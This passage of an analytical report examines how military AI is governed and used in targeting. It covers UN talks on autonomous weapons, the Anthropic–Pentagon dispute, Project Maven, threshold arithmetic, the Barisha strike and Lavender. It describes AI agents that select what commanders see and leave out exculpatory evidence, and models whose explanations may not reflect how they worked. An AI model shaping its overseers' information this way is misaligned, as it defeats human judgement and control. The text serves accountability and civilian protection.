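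The 18 December 2025 draft of the *Rolling text* by the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems (GGE on LAWS, 2025) contained several such obligations. It covered any combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening in those tasks, even if someone had set the parameters of its targets. The draft prohibited the use of inherently indiscriminate weapons, which the law already forbids, and of weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires.

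It then stated that context-appropriate human judgement and control "is needed" for compliance with international law, and that states "should" ensure it through measures such as these:

- A human assesses the legal obligations, within a responsible chain of command and with due regard for ethics.
- Those responsible for using the weapon can anticipate and control its effects, including by limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements.
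- The system cannot significantly change the parameters of its mission without human intervention, for example by learning in the field.
- People can deactivate the weapon in time, "and/or" it carries a mechanism that destroys or disables it.
- The weapon stays within a defined perimeter, and its users direct it only at military objects.

These measures specify a commander's duties in more detail than the American directive does, but they set no numerical limits. A force could limit a weapon to ten minutes or ten days and claim to have met the clause on duration. The "and/or" also matters, because a weapon that disables itself when its battery runs low might satisfy that clause even though nobody could call it back.

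Under further clauses, states were asked to review new weapons and significant modifications, test in realistic simulations, train operators and commanders, and reduce both bias in the data and automation bias. They were also asked to provide interfaces that people can understand and to investigate incidents. Responsibility stayed with states and individuals because they cannot transfer it to a machine.

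### How "human" moved

By July 2026, the central sentence no longer included "context-appropriate" or the restriction to military objectives by nature. At the final session, from 31 August to 4 September, the Chair proposed changing "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgement". The United Nations transcript shows that delegations saw this change as more than stylistic.

Israel welcomed the change because the old phrase, read as one concept, suggested that a human would continue to control a weapon while it operated. Britain considered human mechanisms only one part of the controls that make an attack lawful. Pakistan objected that if only judgement is described as human, a reader may conclude that a machine can exercise control. Sri Lanka wanted judgement to come first because control exists to enforce what a person has judged. Belgium recalled that even the old phrase was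 a compromise for delegations that had first asked for *meaningful* human control.

China also preferred the old order and called human control the core of the provision. But it asked the group to drop the limits on duration and area, arguing that different battles need different measures. A government's support for the word "human" therefore does not reliably show how much it would require of its commanders.

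A second dispute, with larger practical consequences, was over whether people must keep control after launch. Under the Chair's proposal, people exercise control "directly or indirectly, provided they determine" that the attack will comply with the law, based on its anticipated effects. Norway and Pakistan feared that a careful decision before launch would then be enough, whatever happened later. Ireland proposed that people must also remain able to act on their judgement "throughout the operation of the system".

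Suppose a commander sends a weapon to spend two hours searching a valley for armoured vehicles, after checking that no civilians live there. Forty minutes later, refugees enter the valley. Under the Chair's wording, the commander may have done everything required at launch, but Ireland's wording would require the commander to have some way to shrink the search area or end the mission.

Singapore replied that this was impossible in air defence, where missiles arrive within seconds, and that it contradicted the idea of autonomy. Finland noted that every weapon has a point after which nobody can abort the attack. Both objections are sound against a rule that someone must always be able to intervene. Norway read Ireland's wording to mean only that, if the law requires a fresh judgement at some moment, the people responsible must be able to apply the result to the weapon at that moment. This reading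 allows for the air-defence battery but still covers the valley example.

Delegations also disagreed about whether the listed measures were duties. The United States considered three always necessary: a responsible chain of command, an assessment of the expected effects, and measures that limit civilian harm. It would have required the ability to redirect, suspend or cancel an engagement only where feasible. Australia and Israel treated the listed measures as examples. The ICRC regarded every measure as a minimum, because none set a threshold and forces already followed such practices.

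The Chair's proposal also left out the limit on the number of engagements. Denmark approved, but Nigeria, Norway and the ICRC wanted the limit back. Norway said the limit is practical because someone must renew the weapon's authorisation after a set number of attacks. Belgium pointed out that if "a human" may authorise a change to the mission, that human could be an employee of the manufacturer, so it asked for the words "operating the system".

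### The report of 4 September 2026

In March, Belgium warned against deleting paragraphs in a "consensus spree", according to the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF). The group adopted its report by consensus at the end of the session. At a preparatory meeting a week later (listed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*), delegations described what the text had lost. The comparison below draws on their statements and on Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026).

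| Subject | Draft of December 2025 | Report of September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Human element | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgement", which people exercise directly or indirectly |
| Applicable law | International law, in particular humanitarian law | International law applicable in armed conflict |
| Weapons with effects that users cannot anticipate and limit | Use prohibited | No specific prohibition |
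| Changes to the mission by the system | None that are significant without human intervention | No such requirement |
| Modified weapons | States should review significant modifications | No such requirement |
| Ethics | Due regard for ethical considerations | No reference |
| Design and development | Must take the prohibitions and measures into account | No reference |
| Bias | States should prevent and mitigate it | Mitigation kept |
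| Responsibility | Stays with people and states | Kept |

The report also lacks the language on predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability that earlier 2026 texts contained. Human Rights Watch names Russia and the United States among the states that insisted on the cuts. Austria said that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute. Human Rights Watch describes the applicable law in the report as international humanitarian law only, but the Chair and Brazil both quoted the broader phrase in the table. Australia took that phrase to include the law on state responsibility, and Norway thought it would cover human rights law as far as that applies in war.

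Removing the ban on unpredictable weapons is the most serious cut for anyone who has to judge a strike. Brazil said the obligation already follows from humanitarian law, so states are still bound by whatever the general law requires. But investigators can no longer cite an agreed sentence specifically about autonomous weapons. Removing the text on traceability makes their work harder still, because they have little to examine if a force keeps no record of why a weapon chose its target.

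The new definition, by contrast, may reach further than its critics feared. Before its adoption, the Chair stated in a session transcribed by the United Nations that it depends on what a system is *capable* of doing, regardless of what its designers intended. The group had rejected proposals based on purpose or primary function. A system that can engage targets without an operator therefore seems to be covered even when its crew fires every shot manually, as a Patriot crew can. The definition excludes a weapon that attacks only a "specific group of targets" that personnel have themselves determined, such as a particular formation they have identified. If they choose only a class of target, such as tanks, and the machine selects the individual tanks, the weapon is covered. This is close to the American distinction between autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, but with the ambiguity about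 "groups" largely removed.

Governments gave different accounts of what they had agreed. Turkey stated that the elements create no new obligations, that each "must" binds a state only as far as its existing obligations go, and that control and human judgement do not imply constant direct control. It also said the work should not become a step towards a binding instrument. Russia called human control important for compliance with the law but wanted each state to decide its forms and methods, which would make a duty to maintain such control almost impossible to breach.

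The United States praised the clauses on control and judgement as a critical advance and asked for a multi-year mandate with more technical work. China wanted the next mandate to be negotiated by consensus. France and Germany regretted omissions from the text but thought it a good basis. The ICRC considered the text a missed opportunity because it mostly restates general rules, while developers and users need operational guidance. Norway observed that the group had not yet determined the limits of acceptable autonomy.

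### The mandate of November 2026

By early September, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of negotiations, 70 of them among the convention's 128 parties. Brazil, Ireland and New Zealand said that extending the talks would not be enough. Singapore warned that a treaty without the states that build these weapons would hardly be effective.

The Review Conference in Geneva ended on 21 November. It gave the group 2027 and 2028 to draft an international instrument and put off deciding whether the instrument will be legally binding until the drafting is finished, Jurist reports. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had led the campaign for a binding protocol. The coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported negotiating one or were open to it.

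Jurist attributes the outcome to opposition from major military powers, including the United States, which favoured voluntary norms, and Russia, which raised procedural objections and said existing law already governs these weapons. The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026), a Reuters report, also lists Israel among the opponents. The Swiss presidency called the compromise a significant step forward. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules.

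The new mandate goes beyond the last one, which required only elements of an instrument, but it does not yet affect designers or commanders. Their duties come from existing law and their own governments' policies until the group finishes, and will still do so afterwards if the result is voluntary.

### Software that leaves the last click to a person

The UN definition does not cover a program that scores buildings, recommends one and waits for an officer's approval, no matter how quickly the officer approves. The clauses on testing, training and automation bias therefore do not apply to it. In the hypothetical tanker strike, the UN text would not have applied to the software or the officer.

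Directive 3000.09 has a similar gap. Its design rule covers semi-autonomous weapons but not target-ranking software in a headquarters, which is not itself a weapon system. Two more general policies partly fill this gap, though neither is binding: NATO's principles and the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy, a 2023 American initiative. Under the declaration, states should train people who use or approve military AI so that they understand its limits and are less prone to automation bias. Broadly, texts that cover more kinds of AI impose fewer obligations for a particular attack.

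This gives manufacturers an incentive to build a compulsory "approve" button into a weapon, which may move it out of the regulated class without giving the operator any more information or time. Regulators could close this gap by asking, as Blanchard and Bruun do, whether the approval is more than passive. That test is harder to apply than one based on capability, because the same software would pass in one headquarters and fail in another. It would require records of how long officers spent reviewing, what they saw and how often they refused approval.

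The arguments for leaving decision support out of these talks are reasons to cover it in a separate instrument or in national rules, but the UN's new mandate provides neither. One argument is that existing law already binds the officer who approves a strike, and another is that a wider scope would make consensus even less likely. Extending the text to every program involved in targeting might also cover harmless tools such as translation or weather forecasting.

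### Whether the law should set a minimum

Supporters of a legal minimum want more than a restatement of existing law. Austria argues that without common rules each state will interpret the law in its own way, which would undermine it. Panama and Sri Lanka stress responsibility. Criminal liability depends on what a person knew and intended, so if commanders control a weapon only in a technical sense, a court may find that nobody had the state of mind the crime requires. Bangladesh and Nigeria worry that "indirect" control could come to mean control in name only.

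Opponents answer that the law governs results. Israel told the September session that human control is a possible way to comply with humanitarian law but not a rule in itself, and Australia shares this view. Russia sees no convincing case for new restrictions and expects autonomous weapons to reduce harm. India wants rules that take account of states' differing security situations and do not stigmatise the technology. If machines proved better than soldiers at sparing civilians, requiring a person to take part in each decision could lead to more deaths.

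That last point is a reasonable objection to requiring human approval of every engagement. It is a weak one to requiring forces to fix the type of target, the area and the duration in advance, or to stop an attack when circumstances change and stopping is feasible. Air-defence crews could meet such a requirement. The claim that existing law suffices would also be more persuasive if the consensus text had kept the existing rule on unpredictable effects, since states that already regard the rule as law would have given up nothing by repeating it.

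Countries can also limit military AI through national law, which does not need the consent of 128 states. In the US Congress, Senator Elissa Slotkin introduced the AI Guardrails Act in March 2026. The bill would bar the Department of Defense from using autonomous weapons to kill without human authorisation, and from using AI to launch nuclear weapons or conduct mass surveillance of Americans. Congress had already declared in the defence act for 2025 that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human action to carry out a president's nuclear decisions.

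The main difference between a statute of this kind and Directive 3000.09 is that a secretary of defense could not rewrite the statute. Opponents can argue that Congress legislates slowly, that adversaries would know the rule and exploit it, and that a fixed text may suit new weapons poorly. The law would also have to define "authorisation". Letting a commander authorise a whole mission would permit most of what the directive permits, while requiring someone to authorise each target would rule out supervised defences that navies have used for decades, unless the law exempted them.

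### A standard set by contract

In 2026 Anthropic, the supplier of the Claude models, tried to set a minimum of its own. It had been working for the Department of Defense under a July 2025 agreement worth up to $200 million. The agreement allowed Claude to be used for purposes including intelligence analysis and operational planning, but excluded mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The January AI strategy required officials to add "any lawful use" language to the department's AI contracts within 180 days, which conflicted with those exclusions.

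Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in February that autonomous weapons may prove critical for national defence, but that today's frontier models are not reliable enough to power them and that proper oversight for them does not exist. He offered to work with the department on making the models more reliable. The department replied that it had no interest in using AI for either purpose unlawfully, and that a company could not be allowed a say in military operations. Elected governments answer for the use of force, and a commander needs to know that a supplier will not withdraw a tool during a campaign.

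Both sides had a reasonable point. The maker of a model knows its failure rates better than most buyers do, and a company is ordinarily free to decline work. Yet a usage policy is a weak form of arms control, because it covers only one product, which a buyer can replace with a competitor's, and the company may be unable to see how its product is used on a classified network. Anthropic's policy also allowed Claude to help plan strikes as long as a person made the final choice, so its limit roughly matched the UN definition.

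When talks failed on 27 February, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department that night. OpenAI's published terms bar the use of its models to direct autonomous weapons independently where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. That clause may exclude little, because Directive 3000.09 requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" but does not require a human to approve each attack.

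Anthropic sued in March. On 26 March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures, finding that the government had probably punished the company for speaking out. On 8 April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation under a different procurement law, which kept Anthropic out of defence contracts while that case continued. Both rulings were provisional and concerned the government's treatment of a supplier, and neither court was asked how much human judgement an autonomous weapon needs.

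## Finding and nominating targets

A program that recommends targets to a person falls outside the UN text because the person still decides. But by the time that person sees a recommendation, analysts and software have already decided where to look, what counts as suspicious and which of perhaps thousands of candidates to put forward. They do this in phase 2 of the targeting cycle, or during the "find", "fix" and "track" steps when a target appears at short notice. People now make many of these decisions once, by choosing settings that the software then applies to everyone in view.

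*Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare* (Manson, 2026), an extract from Manson's book on the programme, cites an official at the US agency that analyses satellite imagery. The official said that computer vision raised the number of targets the United States could hit in a day from under 100 to 1,000, and that language models then raised it to 5,000. In *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, an interview with Hendrix (2026), Manson added that Maven's designers counted six points in their own decision cycle that involved a person, and that with Maven, computers were replacing people at three of them.

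### Detecting objects in imagery

A vision program learns from pictures in which people have outlined and labelled objects. In a new picture, it marks the regions that resemble those objects, gives each a confidence value and displays the ones above a threshold. A single Maven algorithm might need 10,000 labelled images, according to The Economist's review of Manson's book, *Point, click, destroy* (2026).

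Maven's first algorithms went to Somalia at the end of 2017 and worked badly. They assessed each frame of video separately, so the marks flickered as the software recognised an object in one frame and lost it in the next. They also marked nearly everything, and labelled some clouds as flying school buses. The analysts soon stopped using them. The Maven team then sent someone who understood drone footage to work alongside the analysts, and one question was whether to mark a person with a box or a blob. A blob could hide an object on the person's shoulder that might be a weapon, so the choice affected whether an analyst could see the evidence that separates a fighter from a civilian.

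During one live raid, an algorithm detected a person hiding in bushes whom every human screener had missed. But *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026) reports that more than half of Maven's detections were wrong in this early period.

The software got better, but its performance depended heavily on where it was used. According to The Economist, models with a 70 per cent success rate in Afghanistan fell to 30 per cent in the Philippines, where people were harder to distinguish against green jungle than against dusty ground. In Ukraine in 2022, snow and tanks without turrets caused errors in the algorithms, which the Americans had engineers retrain overnight. Long afterwards, Maven still produced ten incorrect detections for every square kilometre it assessed. At that rate, a search of 500 square kilometres would produce 5,000 incorrect detections. A unit can manage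 that many only if it has enough analysts to remove them and those analysts know how many to expect.

Analysts who check the software's marks can see false ones, but they see mainly the classes of object that the developers chose. Analysts who watched the whole drone feed might also have noticed a market opening or children walking to school. To find out what its software misses, a force has to pay people to watch a sample of the unmarked footage. In some arrangements, there is no picture to look at. Project Ploughshares' *The AI-enhanced kill chain* describes an American exercise in which satellites sent compact, machine-readable estimates of a target's position instead of detailed images, which made the search much faster.

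### How an error travels along the chain

After detection and data fusion, analysts or programs study a person's routine movements and contacts, which is called pattern-of-life analysis. A ranking program then scores the result, and a high score leads to a nomination.

*Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain*, which the AI Now Institute produced with Airwars, a group that records civilian harm in war, follows one invented case through these links. An army is watching a town in enemy territory, and in a month its software has flagged twelve sites with unusual activity, including a disused community centre. The table follows the case from there. The innocent explanations in the last column are illustrative.

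| Link | Output of the software | What the next step takes as given | What may be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anomaly detection | Unmarked trucks come and go at the centre | The site is suspicious | The trucks may carry food aid |
| Phone tracking and translation | A phone enters the area, and its text message reads "launching soon" | An attack is near | Something harmless may be launching |
| SIM registration | The phone belongs to Christo, a man of 30 | Christo sent the message | Someone else may have the phone |
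| Pattern of life | Six calls to enemy soldiers, many online contacts among them, three trips near a base | Christo behaves like a member | A soldier's brother might do all of this |
| Scoring | 7 out of 10, which is the cut-off | Christo is a member | The score measures resemblance |
| Vision software on a drone | Crates, and four "military-aged males" | The men are loading weapons | Size and gait do not reveal what is in a crate |

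The analyst does not read the dialect and the duty translator is unavailable, so no one checks the machine translation. The translation also triggers an emergency protocol that leaves the analyst three minutes to review the evidence behind the score. A mistranslation at the second link would therefore remove most of the time available to discover it. The analyst looks at the posts, contacts and locations, skips the rest and confirms the rating. The software writes an intelligence report, and the unit's command quickly approves sending the drone.

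Two design faults cause most of the problems. First, uncertainty is lost at each handover, so a doubtful translation is passed on without the doubt, and a score of seven is passed on as membership of an army. Second, the evidence looks more varied than it is. If Christo has a brother in the opposing army, that one fact explains the calls, the online contacts and perhaps the trips near the base, yet each raises the score as if it were a separate finding. A better design would keep the doubt attached to each item, label items that share an origin, and require evidence of a different kind before anyone could nominate a person.

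Airwars and AI Now wrote the story to show failures, so it doesn't show how often they happen. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute gives a real parallel, citing an Associated Press investigation into Israel's use of language models on intercepted Arabic. According to the investigation, a model confused "payment" with "payload" and people went onto a target list as a result, but somebody caught the error. Khlaaf also puts the baseline accuracy of AI in warfare at 30 to 60 per cent and likens its use to indiscriminate targeting. Accuracy alone doesn't justify that comparison, because the share of strikes that hit the wrong thing also depends on the checks between detection and strike.

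Fusion can also expose mistakes. If a camera program marks a launcher where radar shows nothing, an analyst has a reason to look again. Manson says in Bateman and Manson (2026), *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*, that Maven now takes in about 179 data feeds. People have told her that such systems could improve accountability, since a tag on every piece of data lets an investigator trace it through the system. For the tags to help before a strike, analysts must also be able to trace the data and have time to do so.

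### Where to set the threshold

Suppose an area has 1,000,000 adults, of whom 2 per cent, or 20,000, are fighters. If a scoring system flags 90 per cent of the fighters and 1 per cent of the civilians, it flags 18,000 fighters and 9,800 civilians. About 35 per cent of the people it flags are therefore civilians.

The developer could truthfully advertise this system as almost 99 per cent accurate, because it classifies 988,200 of the million people correctly. Most of those are civilians whom it rightly ignores. An officer looking at one flagged name needs a different figure, the chance that this person is a civilian. If *p* is the share of fighters in the population, *d* the share of fighters flagged and *c* the share of civilians flagged, that chance is

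*c*(1 − *p*) / [*c*(1 − *p*) + *dp*].

Lowering the threshold flags more fighters and more civilians, but not in equal numbers. The rates in the first and last rows below are also invented.

| Threshold | Fighters flagged | Civilians flagged | Civilians among those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| High (70% of fighters, 0.1% of civilians) | 14,000 | 980 | 6.5% |
| Middle (90% and 1%) | 18,000 | 9,800 | 35% |
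| Low (95% and 3%) | 19,000 | 29,400 | 61% |

Lowering the threshold from middle to low adds 1,000 fighters and 19,600 civilians, so about 95 per cent of the new names are civilians. The share of fighters in the population matters as much as the threshold. In a quieter district where only 0.2 per cent of adults are fighters, the same software at the middle threshold flags 1,800 fighters and 9,980 civilians, so 85 per cent of the people flagged are civilians.

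An independent second check can correct much of this. One that keeps 90 per cent of the fighters and 10 per cent of the civilians would cut the middle list to 16,200 fighters and 980 civilians, or under 6 per cent civilians. A second check that uses the same phone records as the first may remove hardly anyone.

In a real war nobody knows these percentages precisely. Developers can test a system on people whom the force has already identified as fighters, but those are likely to be the easier ones to recognise. Validation and approval come between a flag and a strike, but the threshold determines how many civilians those stages have to screen out. A named commander should therefore set it for a particular area and purpose, after seeing an estimate of how many civilians it will flag, rather than leave it at an engineer's default.

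Commanders have an incentive to set a low threshold for nominating people as targets. Steven Feldstein, a former US official quoted in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), says that armed forces currently deploy targeting systems mainly to generate as many potential high-value targets as possible. A unit that has run short of targets can get more by lowering the threshold, without learning anything new about the people this adds.

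### What counts as a target, and for how long

A threshold sorts people by how closely they resemble a category, which someone must first define. "Fighter" might mean anyone on the payroll of an armed group, including its cooks and clerks, or only those who take part in combat. If the people labelling the training data use the wide meaning and the lawyers assume the narrow one, the software can perform exactly as tested and still nominate people whom the law protects. Vision software has the same problem, because a label such as "military-aged male" describes a person's body and fits a civilian labourer as well as a soldier.

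The category therefore needs a written definition that lawyers, intelligence staff and data labellers have agreed on. Someone also has to check a sample of the labels against that definition, because a contractor's staff may have made them years earlier for a different war.

Someone must also decide how old the data can be. Christo's score combined three months of posts, two weeks of calls and trips from "recent weeks", and someone chose each of those periods. A longer period gathers more evidence, but some of it may be out of date because the cousin has left the army or the warehouse has become a shelter. No single limit suits every target, since a bridge stays where it is, a mobile launcher may be gone in ten minutes, and a building's use can change at a rate somewhere in between. The practical remedy is to give each nomination an expiry time based on how quickly that type of target changes,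 and to remove the target from the list at that time unless somebody has checked it again.

### Evidence or a summary of it

An analyst can review a nomination by opening the pictures, recordings and records behind it, or by reading a summary of them. Language models make reading a summary much more convenient. Suppose a model summarised the Christo file as "a member of the opposing army who visits one of its bases has announced a launch". The evidence would be a score of seven, three sightings near a base and two machine-translated words. Each part of the summary has some basis in the file, but a busy officer who read only the summary could not tell how weak the evidence is.

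Manson says that, as of March 2026, language models were speeding up the steps that lead to a decision in Maven, but were not finding targets in imagery. The next stage is the agent, a language model with memory, tools and software that lets it carry out a task in many steps. The US defence department's AI strategy of January 2026 calls for agents in everything from campaign planning to "kill chain execution".

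In *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026), the philosopher Jovana Davidovic argues that agents used for data fusion may make human judgement ineffectual. These agents are useful because they can direct sensors and change sources without being told to, interpret conflicting material, break a commander's aim into smaller tasks, and draw on what they stored earlier. But the military officer who receives their output reasons from information the system has already selected. Davidovic compares the agent to a police officer who gives a prosecutor the incriminating facts and leaves out the video that supports an alibi. The prosecutor brings the charge in good faith, but the police officer determined the outcome.

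One objection is that people exercise judgement earlier, in design and testing. Davidovic replies that an agent that sets its own sub-goals and learns from its own record can end up behaving very differently from anything the testers saw. Another objection is that a person can supervise the agent as it works. But no one can follow thousands of data streams in real time, so the supervisor would need a second AI, and the same doubt would apply to that AI.

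Commanders, however, have always relied on information that other people selected, as the pilot in Ekelhof's example did. Relying on a model differs partly in scale, and also because a commander can ask a human analyst what they left out and hold them to the answer. A model will generate a fluent answer to the same question, but that answer may not describe how it produced the summary.

Davidovic's conclusion holds for an officer who sees only the agent's finished output. It is less convincing if the officer can open the source behind each sentence, read it in the original language or call someone who can, and see the strongest evidence against the nomination. Forces could require all three, and also keep a log of what the agent discarded for reviewers to sample later. Davidovic recommends stricter testing and fixed controls that no language model interprets. Even with all these measures,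 one person could not use the minutes before a strike to check everything an agent had done, so there is a good case for keeping such agents out of the process when people are being nominated as targets urgently.

### The van at Barisha

On the night of 26 October 2019, US special forces raided the hideout of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near Barisha, in north-western Syria. During the raid, American aircraft fired on a nearby van, killing Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo and blowing off the right hand of their friend Barakat Ahmad Barakat.

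Maven's part in this became public only in 2026, through Manson's book. *Maven's dawn*, an Airwars investigation (Shabibi, 2026), recounts that most American surveillance was focused on the compound when Maven detected a vehicle that people had missed. The ground commander then called in the attack.

The timing comes from a confidential 2020 Pentagon report, which the American broadcaster NPR sued to obtain. According to NPR's *Pentagon files reveal flaws in U.S. claims about Syrian casualties* (2023), troops saw the van at 11.26 p.m., near a crossroads where US forces had just engaged combatants. The van turned towards the compound, with American soldiers about 344 metres ahead, and drove 165 metres without anyone trying to ward it off. At 11.27 an aircraft fired warning shots across the road, 15 to 20 metres in front of the van, and then an airstrike hit it. Even at 15 miles an hour, the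 driver had two or three seconds to react. When the men ran from the van, the Americans fired at them again.

The US military disputes that the men were civilians. General Kenneth McKenzie, who commanded the operation, said the van had "displayed hostile intent", and the 2020 report found that the men posed a threat because they had not heeded the warning fire. A pilot thought secondary explosions showed weapons on board, though the report could not establish what had exploded. An early official claim that the van had fired on helicopters was wrong. The report's analyst recommended a secret annex explaining why the men counted as combatants, if the intelligence supported it, but Central Command later found no record of one.

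Barakat says the three were driving home from work at an olive press, had no weapons and saw no earlier warning. Relatives told NPR (2020) that the Qurmos, who were cousins, ran a van service. The military's reviewers counted the lack of metadata against the photographs of the wreck, but most social media companies strip metadata automatically, as Just Security's *Baghdadi Raid Documents Suggest New US Standards for Assessing Civilian Harm* points out. In 2024 Central Command promised a "final determination" of the men's status, according to NPR's *The Pentagon is reinvestigating if troops killed civilians* (2024), but it never released the result. The public evidence supports Barakat's account considerably better than the military's.

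Maven correctly detected a vehicle on the road. If the men were civilians, the mistake was in judging the vehicle to be a threat, and people made that judgment. The alert may still have contributed, because a vehicle marked on a screen during a raid by software built to find enemies can look more sinister than one a soldier happens to notice. The published accounts do not establish what the commander saw or knew about Maven's error rate.

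At 15 miles an hour, the van would have covered those 165 metres in about 25 seconds and reached the soldiers about 50 seconds after the turn. Nobody could have identified the men in that time, but someone could have warned them at the start of the 165 metres instead of the end, and watched whether they slowed down. Before firing again, the crew could have looked for weapons on the men running away. The road was on the shortest route from the olive press to Barakat's village, so planners could have asked days earlier who used it at night and decided how to stop a car there.

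### What AI can notice that people miss

The best argument for AI at this stage is that people miss civilians too. The Economist reports that American forces were about to launch a drone strike when an analyst saw a shepherd walking into view. The analyst had taken 40 seconds to notice him. When the Maven team later ran its software on the same video, it detected the shepherd in less than a second, a difference that could save a life when a strike is seconds from launch.

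Maven can also show protected places to the person who decides. Its map outlines possible targets in yellow, and friendly forces, schools, hospitals and other no-strike zones in blue, according to *Maven, a system that analyzes satellite data to identify targets*. The blue outlines are only as accurate as the list they are drawn from, which may not include a clinic that opened last month.

In 2021, an American drone strike that did not use Maven killed ten civilians in Kabul. One member of the Maven team later argued that the victims would have lived if the military had applied AI to its drone feeds sooner. Another, discussing a friendly-fire attack, said an algorithm would never have taken the shot. Both claims are possible, but nobody tested them.

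The shepherd case is better evidence because someone did run the test. But the test used only one video, chosen after the event, and does not show how often the software detects a shepherd when none is there. Kraus thinks AI can save lives by spotting civilians quickly, but that the net effect of automation on civilian deaths is unclear, partly because efficient targeting may lead commanders to order more strikes. Shabibi's analysis of Somalia found no evidence that Maven reduced harm there.

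A force that wants targeting software to help protect civilians can design it for that purpose. The software should use a low threshold when it looks for civilians and a high one when it looks for targets, because wrongly identifying someone as a civilian causes a delay and perhaps the loss of a target, whereas wrongly identifying someone as a fighter can lead to an innocent person's death. Developers would also need to train and test the software on children, farm workers and ambulances as thoroughly as on tanks, and the display would have to make possible civilians at least as conspicuous as possible targets. If a force measures only how many enemy vehicles the software finds, it does not have a tool for protecting civilians.

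### Signs that control has been lost

Much of the evidence of a failure at this stage is in settings, files and logs, so an inspector can look for it before any strike goes wrong:

- Nobody can say who set the threshold or on what test, or somebody lowered it when the target list ran short.
- The unit's error rates come from another country, season or type of terrain.
- Lawyers, analysts and the people who labelled the data give different definitions of "fighter".
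- A report states as fact something that entered the chain as a score or a machine translation.
- All the evidence for a nomination leads back to one phone or one camera.
- Analysts cannot open the original image or recording, or have nobody who understands the language.
- Nominations carry no dates and never expire.

A very low rejection rate is another warning sign. Kraus quotes an officer who described agreeing with the algorithm's conclusions in a rapid "Accept. Accept. Accept." The rate is ambiguous by itself, because analysts should accept nearly everything from a system that is nearly always right. A force can find out whether analysts are checking by slipping nominations it knows to be false into a realistic exercise run at the usual pace. If the analysts accept those too, their approval of real nominations is no evidence that anyone has checked them.

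## Approving targets: time, staff and information

A nomination that passes the analysts' checks goes to someone with the authority to order an attack. Dynamic targeting does not allow for days of staff work beforehand, so the approval may be the only time anyone reviews the whole case.

### What an approver has to settle

Suppose a commander must decide whether to strike an attack-drone repair workshop on the ground floor of a block of flats. Proper approval requires five pieces of work, and software can now draft at least part of each.

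| Step | What the approver has to settle | What software can draft |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and status | Is this the building in the reports, and does the enemy still repair drones there? | A classification with a confidence score, a summary of the reports |
| Civilian harm | How many people live upstairs, and are they at home? | An estimate of casualties |
| Weapon | Would a smaller bomb, another angle or another hour spare the flats? | A suggested weapon, ranked options |
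| Proportionality | Would the expected deaths be excessive for the loss of this workshop? | Legal guidance, the text of an assessment |
| Reasons | What convinced the approver, and what doubts remained? | The text of the record |

Once a target is identified, the American Maven system recommends strike options and weapons, and an officer then authorises the strike or forwards the file for further approval, according to Vision of Humanity, a site run by the Institute for Economics and Peace. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) reports that armed forces are also starting to use AI when weighing expected civilian harm. In *Written Statement for the Record*, testimony to Congress, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Stanley (2026), says that some of the department's AI agents give real-time guidance on the law of armed conflict, but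 does not mention commanders using them to approve strikes.

The steps depend on one another. A smaller bomb lowers the expected harm but may leave the workshop standing. At three in the morning, the mechanics may have gone home while the families are asleep upstairs. An approver who receives a single finished package, with one weapon and one estimate, cannot compare these options. The screen should show at least the next-best option alongside the proposed one, with the harm expected from each.

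Recording the reasons for approving a target is probably the worst task to give a language model, though it looks like the easiest. The model can write a sound legal justification for a decision an officer made in ten seconds, but an investigator who reads it later will learn nothing about what the officer considered. Two sentences in the officer's own words are more useful, provided they state what convinced the officer and what would have led to a refusal.

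Small Wars Journal's *Human-in-the-Loop or Loophole?* (2026), by the research analyst Khyati Singh, proposes three tests for the person who approves a target. The operator must be able to explain why the system recommends the target and which objects it cannot tell apart, such as a weapon and a shovel. They must also have enough time for a real legal assessment and be free to reject even a recommendation with high statistical confidence. Singh asks for realistic time standards but doesn't specify how many minutes, so whoever writes a force's standing orders still has to decide.

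### The 20-second review in Gaza

The fullest public account of how targets are approved in a real war concerns Lavender, a program that the Israeli military reportedly used in Gaza to mark people as suspected members of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The journalist Yuval Abraham described it in April 2024 in the Israeli publications +972 and Local Call, based on accounts from six intelligence officers.

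In a passage reprinted by Longreads (2024), Abraham writes that early in the war the army gave officers sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists, without requiring them to check thoroughly why the software had marked someone or to examine the raw intelligence. One officer normally spent about 20 seconds on each person before authorising a bombing, only to confirm that the target was male. The officers knew that the software made what they regarded as errors in about 10 per cent of cases and occasionally marked people with only a loose connection to a militant group. According to Fortune's (2024) summary of the investigation, before this war the military had allowed assassinations only after a thorough assessment found the target to be a senior Hamas operative.

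Lavender at one point listed 37,000 potential targets, according to Vision of Humanity. If a tenth of those were errors, about 3,700 people were listed wrongly. The military did not necessarily attack everyone on the list, so these figures are not counts of deaths. Since neither group recruits women, checking the target's sex can catch some mistakes, such as when a fighter has passed his phone to his wife, but it cannot reveal that the software marked a man by mistake.

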